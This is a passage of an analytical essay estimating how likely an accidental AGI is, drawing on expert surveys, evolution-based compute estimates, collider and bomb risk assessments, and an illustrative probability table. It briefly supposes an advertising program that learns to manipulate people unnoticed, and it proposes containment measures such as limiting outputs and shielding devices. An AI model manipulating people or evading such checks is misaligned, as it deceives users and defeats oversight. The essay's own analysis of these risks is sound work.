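Accidental discoveries in other fields are better evidence about how the physical substrate for an artificial general intelligence might arise than about how the intelligence itself might. Given the history of superconductors, it is quite believable that somebody will stumble on a material that can compute in unexpected ways. Turning that material into a general intelligence would still take a selection process with a broad objective. The only two such processes known to have produced anything close to general intelligence are biological evolution and the deliberate training of AI models.

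### Accidents that nobody recorded

Lists of famous cases cannot show how often laboratory accidents lead to major discoveries, because people remember the spill that led to a new material and forget the thousands that led to nothing. Yaqub's original collection had 118 examples, but nobody knows how many accidents they came from. If the total was 10,000, about 1 in 85 led to a notable discovery, and if it was a million, only about 1 in 8,500 did.

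Stories of accidental discovery are not always reliable. Merton thought many were exaggerated or legendary and tried to check them, often without success. Scientific papers also tend to leave out dead ends and present the work as a tidy argument.

Other biases make accidental discoveries seem rarer than they are. Researchers may hide the role of luck because they want credit for skill, and some discoveries are lost because nobody recognises them. A student named Scott found evidence that a secretion from the pancreas controls how the body uses sugar. His supervisor dismissed the idea and edited the article before publication, and years later wrote to accept much of the blame. If Hahn and Strassmann had not tested their "radium" so carefully, Fermi's experiments might have been regarded for longer as the discovery of element 93.

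Natural reactors are an unusual case because scientists can also identify uranium deposits where no reactor formed, since a reactor permanently changes its uranium. In the 1950s the chemist Paul Kuroda worked out that natural reactors were possible, but he found no sign of one in ores from several places. Scientists have still found them only in and around Oklo. There is no comparable record of unusual materials that failed to compute, because hardly anyone has tested whether such materials can.

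## Why do most researchers think the scenario improbable?

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI researchers on whether AGI could come about by accident. That most of them think it improbable is inferred from remarks by a few individuals and from the fact that nearly all attempts at AGI consist of designing and training software. Many researchers have probably never considered the question, so the arguments deserve more weight than the apparent consensus.

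### What experts said about unknown methods

The nearest thing to a relevant poll dates from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a questionnaire they sent to 549 people: participants in conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the field's most cited authors. They received 170 responses. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. These are some of the results:

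| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Other methods "currently completely unknown" | 32.5% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Almost a third of respondents thought that a completely unknown method might be among the most important. This does not show that they expected an accident, because researchers could discover a new method and then use it on purpose. It also does not show that they had physics in mind, because an unknown method could be a new algorithm. The percentages add up to about 470%, which means the average respondent ticked nearly five options, so ticking one did not mean preferring it. Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the list. They included the question partly to make people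 think about what such a machine would involve before asking them when it would arrive.

Most of the respondents were also the wrong people to ask about physics. PT-AI, the website of one of the conferences, lists 107 computer scientists among them and only 10 people from mathematics or physics. One of the computer scientists, Benjamin Kuipers, mentioned the role of "unknown unknowns" in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, but he was writing about modelling the mind.

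The approach that has made the most progress since then combines neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. All three were on the list, but researchers also needed network designs that did not yet exist in 2013.

Later surveys are larger but do not address the question any more directly. The research group AI Impacts ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers predicted the pace, nature and effects of AI progress. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

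In a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Voss (2026) in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats whether scaling will be enough as one of the main disagreements in the field. Researchers who think an ingredient is missing have to allow that somebody could find it by accident, but they generally expect to find it by looking for it.

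### Is it possible to know enough only by mistake?

In *AI origin question* (2015), hairyfigment, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked how AGI might plausibly come into existence. The suggestions included a better version of Siri and programs that write advertisements, trade shares, make viral music videos or look for threats to national security. Another user, Manfred, replied that if people knew enough to make one of these programs generally intelligent by mistake, they would know enough to make an AGI intentionally. Manfred thought AGI would most plausibly be made intentionally.

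David Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible, but he compared hoping to create it without understanding how it works to hoping that skyscrapers will learn to fly if people build them tall enough.

Deutsch's comparison fails if a process can produce intelligence without anyone understanding it, as evolution did. Training a language model also takes little theory of language, and nobody gives the model anything like a dictionary. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2018 lecture that such a system has a lot of linguistic knowledge, but "it wasn't put in by people" (quoted in an extract from a book by Robert Wright, Fortune, 2026).

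Experts once expected understanding the brain to matter more for building AI. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll from a 2006 conference on the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of the 89 people who answered one question, only 5 thought scientists already understood the brain's basic operations well enough for a machine to simulate human thought, and 19 thought scientists never would. Scientists still lack a full account of those operations, yet machines now do original mathematics.

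A weaker version of Manfred's argument holds. Developers may not understand intelligence, but they need a procedure that produces it, and one that works by accident will also work when used deliberately. People who want AGI have more reason to use such a procedure than people who want better advertisements. But as hairyfigment replied, knowledge builds up gradually, and companies may use it to make money before anyone realises that it is enough for AGI.

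Events have mostly supported Manfred's view. In 2015 hairyfigment wrote that the people trying to make AGI seemed like "kooks" with little respectable support. The founders of OpenAI announced it the following month, and AGI became its stated aim.

Both were discussing ordinary software, where the programmer has to supply whatever makes the program work. A physical search can get part of the solution from the material, as Thompson's did when it found a timer he could not identify. Someone who made an intelligent device this way might not know enough to make another. The argument from knowledge is therefore weak if the accident depends on an uncharacterised effect or an undiscovered law. If it depends on unexplained computation, the argument shows that a deliberate AGI is more likely than an accidental one, but Manfred needed a stronger conclusion to rule out the accident.

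### Would lesser machines come first?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who used to run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, argued that people would see AGI coming (Brooks 2017). He complained about films that add one astonishing machine to an otherwise unchanged world. In *Blade Runner*, for example, a detective calls an almost human robot from a coin-operated pay phone. Brooks wrote that we "will not suddenly be surprised" by superintelligent machines, because less capable ones will come first and the world will adapt to them. He expected belligerent machines to appear before any that wanted to destroy humanity, and grumpy ones before those.

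Brooks was answering fears about hostile or misguided superintelligence. But if he was right, an AGI is also unlikely to appear unexpectedly in a battery laboratory.

The same essay contains a counterexample, the success of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), which Brooks described as an isolated event that "no one was able to predict". He accepted that other neglected areas of AI research might produce similar jumps. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

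Since then, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table shows some of these errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, and the time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

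| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

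Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than average. Forecasts about mathematics were especially far off. In late 2025, the most sceptical quarter of an expert panel gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the most optimistic quarter gave 81% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). AI did so less than a year later.

Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI becoming superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against the data in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%.

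These errors were all about timing. Less capable machines did come first, as Brooks expected. AI scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94%, and anyone could follow the results. The forecasters underestimated how quickly one stage would follow another, but no unwatched company or laboratory surprised them with an AGI.

Less capable machines serve as a warning only if somebody is measuring them. Todd attributes some of the errors to a misunderstanding about growth, since going from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A system that starts at 1% and doubles its score every year reaches only 8% after three years, but 32% after five. An AI company would have plotted the early scores, but they would look like noise to a laboratory that was testing a material for something else.

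A warning may also be mistaken for success. As hairyfigment pointed out, a program that learned to manipulate people while selling advertisements would not necessarily arouse suspicion, because selling advertisements was its job. The weaker versions may all appear within a single experiment. Thompson's circuits, for example, went from useless to almost perfect in two or three weeks on one chip.

The argument from gradual progress is strongest against unexplained computation in the AI industry, because companies there release and test one model after another. It is weaker against an uncharacterised effect in a laboratory device, and very weak against an undiscovered law of physics, which might make a large difference all at once.

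Brooks also objects that nobody can refute an argument that relies on unknown technology. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. After seeing it glow, play music and display his own book, Newton might wonder whether it could also turn lead into gold, and he would have no reason to suspect that it needed charging. Similarly, people can claim that an undiscovered law has any power they like. The objection is a good reason to ask exactly what a proposed law would do, as Aaronson did with time loops and soap bubbles, though it does not show that no such law exists.

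### How expensive is a blind search?

If nobody designs the intelligence, some other process has to produce it. Evolution is the only process known to have produced intelligence without a designer, so the amount of trial and error it took gives a rough idea of how much an accident might need.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the cost of simulating every nervous system for a billion years. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second, so the total is:

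10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations

More detailed models of neurons require much more computation, and cruder ones require less. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish the job in one year. Multiplying these speeds by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives the totals below.

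Cotra (2020) made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which forecasts when AI would transform the world. Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution since the first neurons by 10²⁵ operations per second, and treated the result, about 10⁴¹ operations, as an upper bound on the computation AI developers would need.

| Process | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
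| A million fast AI chips running for a year | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Evolution of nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution of nervous systems (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Leading companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train their newest models, so the second row is a rough substitute for the models of 2026. It is based on chips that perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times as many as a good AI chip from 2022, and is probably more computing than a single model uses. Cotra's figure for evolution is still about 300 billion times larger.

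Part of the difference comes from evolution's inefficiency at producing intelligence. Natural selection also worked on immune systems, camouflage and everything else that helps an animal survive. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer who avoided this waste might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵, but said they had no good basis for choosing among these figures.

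The success of language models suggests that intelligence can be created with far less computation than evolution used. But the reduction comes from choosing a good objective, good data and an efficient training method, and nobody makes those choices for an accidental process. The less computation it takes to create intelligence deliberately, the less we can infer from evolution about how much AI companies need, but a blind search still needs as much as ever.

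More computing power would not close the gap soon. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which combines spending on chips, their price and improvements in training methods. Even so, a tenfold increase in effective compute would only reduce the gap from a factor of 300 billion to 30 billion.

A search using physical devices does not have to simulate anything, but each design still has to be tested in real time. Shulman and Bostrom considered evolving physical robots and thought that repeating important steps of evolution this way might take millions of years. Thompson needed about five seconds to test each circuit, so a million copies of his equipment could test about 6 trillion circuits a year. One estimate cited by Shulman and Bostrom puts the number of creatures that have ever lived at 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰.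 Most of those were microbes without neurons, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but the search would be practical only if the exaggeration were enormous.

The number of operations may not be the best measure of evolution's work. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, review criticisms of Cotra's estimate and offer an alternative based on thermodynamics.

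### Was our evolution a fluke?

All these estimates assume that Earth was a typical planet. Intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did, so our existence may provide no evidence about how difficult it was. If only one planet with life in a million produced intelligence, a search would on average have to repeat evolution a million times, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations would become 10⁴⁷.

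Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and must judge how the coin landed.

One approach, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails, only 1% are, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Another approach adds the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence that many people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

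The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since more observers would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Without the assumption, the fact that humans evolved does not show that intelligence evolves easily, and we have to look for evidence in animals that are not our ancestors.

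Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools independently of us. Our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows can also make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Human observers could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so these animals suggest that evolving memory and tool use from a simple nervous system is not extraordinarily hard. They do not show whether the first neurons, or the last steps to human intelligence, needed extraordinary luck.

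The argument that the search would take too much effort is strong against an accident in which people try variants of a device blindly, even if the device contains an uncharacterised effect. It does not apply to unexplained computation in a trained network, because training takes far less effort than blind search. An undiscovered law could also be an exception, but only if it made searching easy.

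### What would a battery learn?

A stray physical process has no objective, no information about the world and no output that anyone can read. The chemist's new battery material, for example, receives only voltage, temperature and perhaps some vibration. One temperature reading every second for ten years would amount to more than 300 million readings, but they would contain nothing about French grammar or divorce law. Even perfect prediction of those readings would capture only patterns such as when the laboratory turns its heating on.

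AGI also involves the ability to learn, and a newborn baby can learn despite knowing very little, so a lack of knowledge might not rule out AGI. But the baby's ability to learn comes from evolution, which tested its ancestors' brains against the world for hundreds of millions of years. The baby can also cry, grasp and look around, and its parents respond. The battery did not evolve, and it can respond to its surroundings only by changing its voltage or heating up.

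Inputs can appear without anyone planning them, as they did in Layzell's radio circuits, and so can an objective. A battery manufacturer that keeps adjusting its recipe, and sells more of the batteries that last longest, is in effect selecting for long battery life. An ability to plan would not help a battery sell, and would probably use up some of its charge.

The programs on hairyfigment's list are very different. A share-trading program aims for profit, takes in prices and news, and outputs orders to buy or sell. Another forum user, Viliam, thought this program had the greatest incentive to become general, because it would have to judge companies of every kind. For example, valuing a company that claimed to make nanotechnology would require telling a realistic project from nice-sounding nonsense.

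This is the most serious objection for a material that nobody is training. It applies equally to an uncharacterised effect and an undiscovered law, since neither would specify what the material should compute. This lack of a specification also helps explain why Bostrom doubted that a network would wake up by itself, and why storms have not become intelligent. The objection does not apply to unexplained computation in AI systems, because their developers supply the objective, the data and the outputs.

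### Could an accident still come first?

Deliberate projects have an enormous lead. To produce the first AGI, an accident would have to overtake companies that are spending billions of dollars trying to build it. Brockman and Huang say AGI has already arrived, although their companies profit from that belief.

The evidence for their view is substantial. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. However, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that people still choose the research agenda, suggest the initial strategies and interpret the results. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts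 think AI far beyond human ability could arrive as soon as 2027.

If AGI already exists, an accident cannot produce the first one. If it is a few years away, an accident would have to happen within those years to produce the first. This argument applies to all three meanings of unknown physics because it is about time and money. It does not show that an accidental AGI will never appear, since one created in 2040 would still be accidental even if others came before it.

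Anyone who discovered a material that computed unusually well would also find rich companies competing to buy it. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd. Such customers would deliberately supply data, objectives and scale, much as drug companies did with penicillin, so the AGI would be deliberate even though the material was found by luck. The AGI would be accidental only if nobody recognised what the material was doing, and in that case nobody would have a reason to pay for more of it.

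## How could its probability be estimated, and what would raise it?

Accidental AGI has no known past cases, so any estimate of its probability has to come from reasoning about physics that people may not fully understand. Scientists faced the same problem when they assessed whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

### Igniting the atmosphere

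Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air. If each burning region released enough energy to ignite the next, the fire would spread around the world. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument against this. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose it as radiation. Where they had no data, they made pessimistic assumptions. For example, nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that every direct hit would cause a reaction.

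Even so, the energy losses always exceeded the gains, according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could have produced them, and another effect would then have carried away more energy.

The three physicists did not estimate the probability of the disaster. They mentioned a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and asked for further work. Yet in a 1959 interview Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the odds of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that they came out slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced this figure.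 He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

In 1979 two physicists at Livermore asked what it would take for a nuclear bomb to ignite the oceans. They found that seawater would need about 20 times as much deuterium as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. For accidental AGI too, asking what conditions it would require is more useful than asking how likely it is, because people can watch for conditions even when they cannot calculate odds.

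### Cosmic rays and colliders

In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the nuclei it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the planet. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for such a disaster in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, and considered each unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps would have to last long enough to be dangerous, the collider would have to produce them, and they would have to be negatively charged so that they attracted nuclei.

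They also gave an argument that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Iron nuclei among them have collided with iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying it. RHIC was due to produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, although these would be between gold nuclei and at higher energies than most of the natural ones.

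Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, applied the argument to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. They multiplied the rate at which sufficiently energetic cosmic rays arrive by the Earth's area and its age:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per cm² per second × 5 × 10¹⁸ cm² × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²² collisions

The collider's two largest detectors expected about 10¹⁷ collisions each, so nature had already run the whole experiment on Earth more than 100,000 times.

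This reasoning had a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving fast and might fly through the Earth, whereas a collider's products can be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that electrically charged black holes would still have stopped inside the Earth, and that very dense stars, which have survived, would have stopped even uncharged ones.

Physicists more than once replaced their arguments that black holes from colliders posed no danger. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Frank Wilczek, one of the RHIC reviewers, had given theoretical reasons why colliders of that era could not make black holes, but later work in string theory undermined those reasons. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that CERN's 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating at once, while its 2008 report relied mainly on cosmic rays. The conclusion stayed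 the same, but the earlier arguments had been weaker than they looked.

The survival of the universe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves in a place that has survived. One fear was that a collision might trigger a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Jaffe and colleagues noted that about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had occurred without triggering such a change, and put the chance that RHIC would trigger one below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out the survival bias in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. They used the Earth's relatively late formation to correct for it, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below 10⁻¹² a year.

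Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was also flawed. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent showed that most of the catastrophes they considered could not destroy a planet before it formed, so a planet's formation date could not be used to estimate how common they were. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They now use the formation date only for the disaster that spreads at the speed of light, and rely on the survival of other planets and old stars for the rest.

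Kent complained more broadly that people mistook upper bounds for estimates. A bound of one in a million means that the evidence rules out a higher risk, but the actual risk could be lower. He also thought the bounds were too high to be reassuring. Under one set of assumptions, the first version of the RHIC review allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed the remark after he criticised it, and said their case rested on theory.

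Rocks and storms have never become intelligent, which suggests that accidental AGI is unlikely. This argument resembles the one from cosmic rays and has a similar gap, because materials in nature have never been trained on text or video.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the LHC review, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small is believable only if the argument behind it contains no mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for one:

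P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the event people fear, and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so you give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and you think that even then the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening. This gives:

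P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The estimated probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. One argument for RHIC's safety had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

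An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. A calculation that mixed up metric and imperial units destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The Castle Bravo nuclear test has been cited as an example of a faulty model, although Los Alamos scientists have since disputed that explanation. Lord Kelvin relied on a faulty theory when he calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not account for the heat from radioactivity, which had not yet been discovered. His case is the closest of the three to an undiscovered law of physics, since checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

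Estimates of the same risk can differ widely, as they did for the Space Shuttle. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers expected about one in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights.

A flawed argument could also have overstated the danger, but a probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that the formula would make even dropping a pencil seem too risky, since nobody can be certain that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

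This reply helps to sort cases of accidental AGI. A new battery material that nobody trains is much like the pencil, because no known mechanism would organise it. A mistake in the argument against accidental AGI would matter more for a search that tests thousands of arrangements of a physical device against a broad objective, because the search provides such a mechanism.

Independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Carroll's argument that physicists would already have found any law that matters to everyday objects is largely independent of the argument that a stray physical process has no objective. Both would have to be wrong for an undiscovered law to produce AGI by accident in an untrained material.

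### An illustrative estimate

Suppose we want to estimate the probability that someone will unintentionally create an AGI by the end of 2046, whether or not other AGIs already exist. **Every number in this table is an assumption** chosen to show how the calculation works. No experiment or survey has measured any of them. Each row assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Undiscovered law | Uncharacterised effect | Unexplained computation |
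|---|---|---|---|
| A device's abilities depend on it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Selection shapes the device using a broad objective, rich data and useful outputs | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| The scale and method are sufficient for general intelligence | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| This happens in a project that is not aiming for AGI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Product | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |

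The first row reflects the strong evidence against new laws in everyday matter. It also reflects the facts that Thompson's circuit depended on an uncharacterised effect and that every large neural network involves unexplained computation. In the second row, physical searches get a low number because they have so far had narrow objectives, such as telling two tones apart. In the third row, an undiscovered law gets a higher number than an uncharacterised effect because it might make up for a lack of scale. The 1 in 2 reflects the dispute about whether current AI methods are enough.

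Changing any one number tenfold changes the product tenfold, so the most important number is the one people are least sure of. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper on why we see no aliens, measures that uncertainty by how many powers of ten the reasonable values cover. For an undiscovered law, the first row matters most. Somebody who takes Penrose seriously might assume 1 in 100, and a confident particle physicist 1 in 10 billion, a range of eight powers of ten. For an uncharacterised effect, the second row probably matters most, since values from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 all seem defensible.

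For unexplained computation, the estimate depends more on how "accident" is defined than on any fact about machines. If it counts as an accident when a company tries to build a better chatbot and gets an AGI, the 1 in 10 could be close to 1, and the product would be about 1 in 2. The probability is zero if only the first AGI ever built counts and OpenAI's Greg Brockman is right that AGI has already arrived.

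### How multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make an outcome look much less likely than it is, a common mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

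Part of the problem is that success at one stage is evidence about the next. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought. Similarly, anyone who trains a physical device on rich data is probably a large organisation that can also afford to do so at scale. If this raised the third number for an uncharacterised effect from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the product would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000.

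People also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a longer list of conditions produces a smaller result. Assigning 50% to each of twenty conditions gives less than one in a million, even if most of them are actually nearly certain. And a single chain of conditions leaves out other routes to AGI. An AGI made of living nerve cells, for example, might not need to be nearly as large as one made of gold particles, and its probability would have to be added to the total.

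Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that he had allowed for the links between stages and had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. Before anyone called the method a fallacy, he wanted to see more examples of people using it and whether it had been useful. The method is sound if each probability really assumes that the earlier conditions hold, but people find that hard to imagine.

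Using a single number for each condition can also hide the chance that their product is tiny. Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine conditions for intelligent life to arise around a star, where each condition's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use the middle value, 0.1, for each, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy with 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you draw the nine values at random for each of many simulated galaxies, about 21% of the galaxies are empty, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

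For a rare danger, the same uncertainty can raise the estimate. Suppose you think the second number for an uncharacterised effect is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The middle value is 1 in 100, but the average, which is the right value to use for a single overall probability, is about 1 in 27. Using the average raises the product from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 27,000.

Allowing for a flaw in the argument changes the smallest estimate most. Ord and colleagues' example assumes a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and a one in a thousand risk if the argument is flawed. With those assumptions, the estimate for an undiscovered law rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in a million. The estimate for an uncharacterised effect rises by only 10%, and the estimate for unexplained computation hardly changes.

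### Searches on real devices

Automated search over physical hardware would raise the probability estimate for an uncharacterised effect, because it can find and use effects that nobody has included in a simulator. The first sign would probably be a design that works on one device but fails on an apparently identical one, as happened with the circuits that Whitley and colleagues evolved.

Testing every successful design on a second device takes little effort. If the design fails there, it probably relies on something the designers have not characterised. If it works, it may still rely on an unknown effect that both devices share, so it also helps to compare it with a simulation, change the temperature and switch off nearby equipment. Layzell only learned that some of his oscillators depended on a soldering iron because somebody unplugged it.

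Richer objectives and data would raise the probability more than stranger hardware would. A search that rewarded a device for predicting video, controlling a robot and answering questions might produce an ability to plan. The earliest sign would be success at a task that the search had not scored. Researchers could detect this by running a short automatic test of unrelated tasks each time they make the device ten times larger.

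They could also limit the device's connections until they know what it can do. A device with one slow output channel and no internet access has few ways to affect anything. Removing the wires may not be enough, since Layzell's circuits picked up radio signals through tracks on the circuit board. A closed metal box would block most such signals.

### Large analogue machines

The probability could rise if companies built very large analogue computers before measuring how the parts behave. Digital chips erase small disturbances, but analogue chips can pass them on, and training may tune the computer to use them. IBM, by contrast, measured how its memory cells behaved before using millions of them.

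Engineers might first notice that a large device departs from its model more than a small one did. If ten parts behave as predicted, a thousand only roughly and a million not at all, the model is missing some interaction between them. It takes little extra effort to build the machine in steps, compare each size with the prediction and stop to investigate when the gap grows.

Logging power use is also easy, and an unexplained rise while a machine should be idle would be a reason to inspect it. But normal power use would prove little. Thompson's circuit dropped to its resting power while it was somehow storing the length of a pulse. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would be hard to spot in a data-centre rack that uses tens of thousands.

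### Laboratories run by AI

At Berkeley's A-Lab, robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays through the night. An AI system interprets each result and proposes the next experiments. If a rack jams, a graduate student gets an alert and may be able to fix the problem remotely. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

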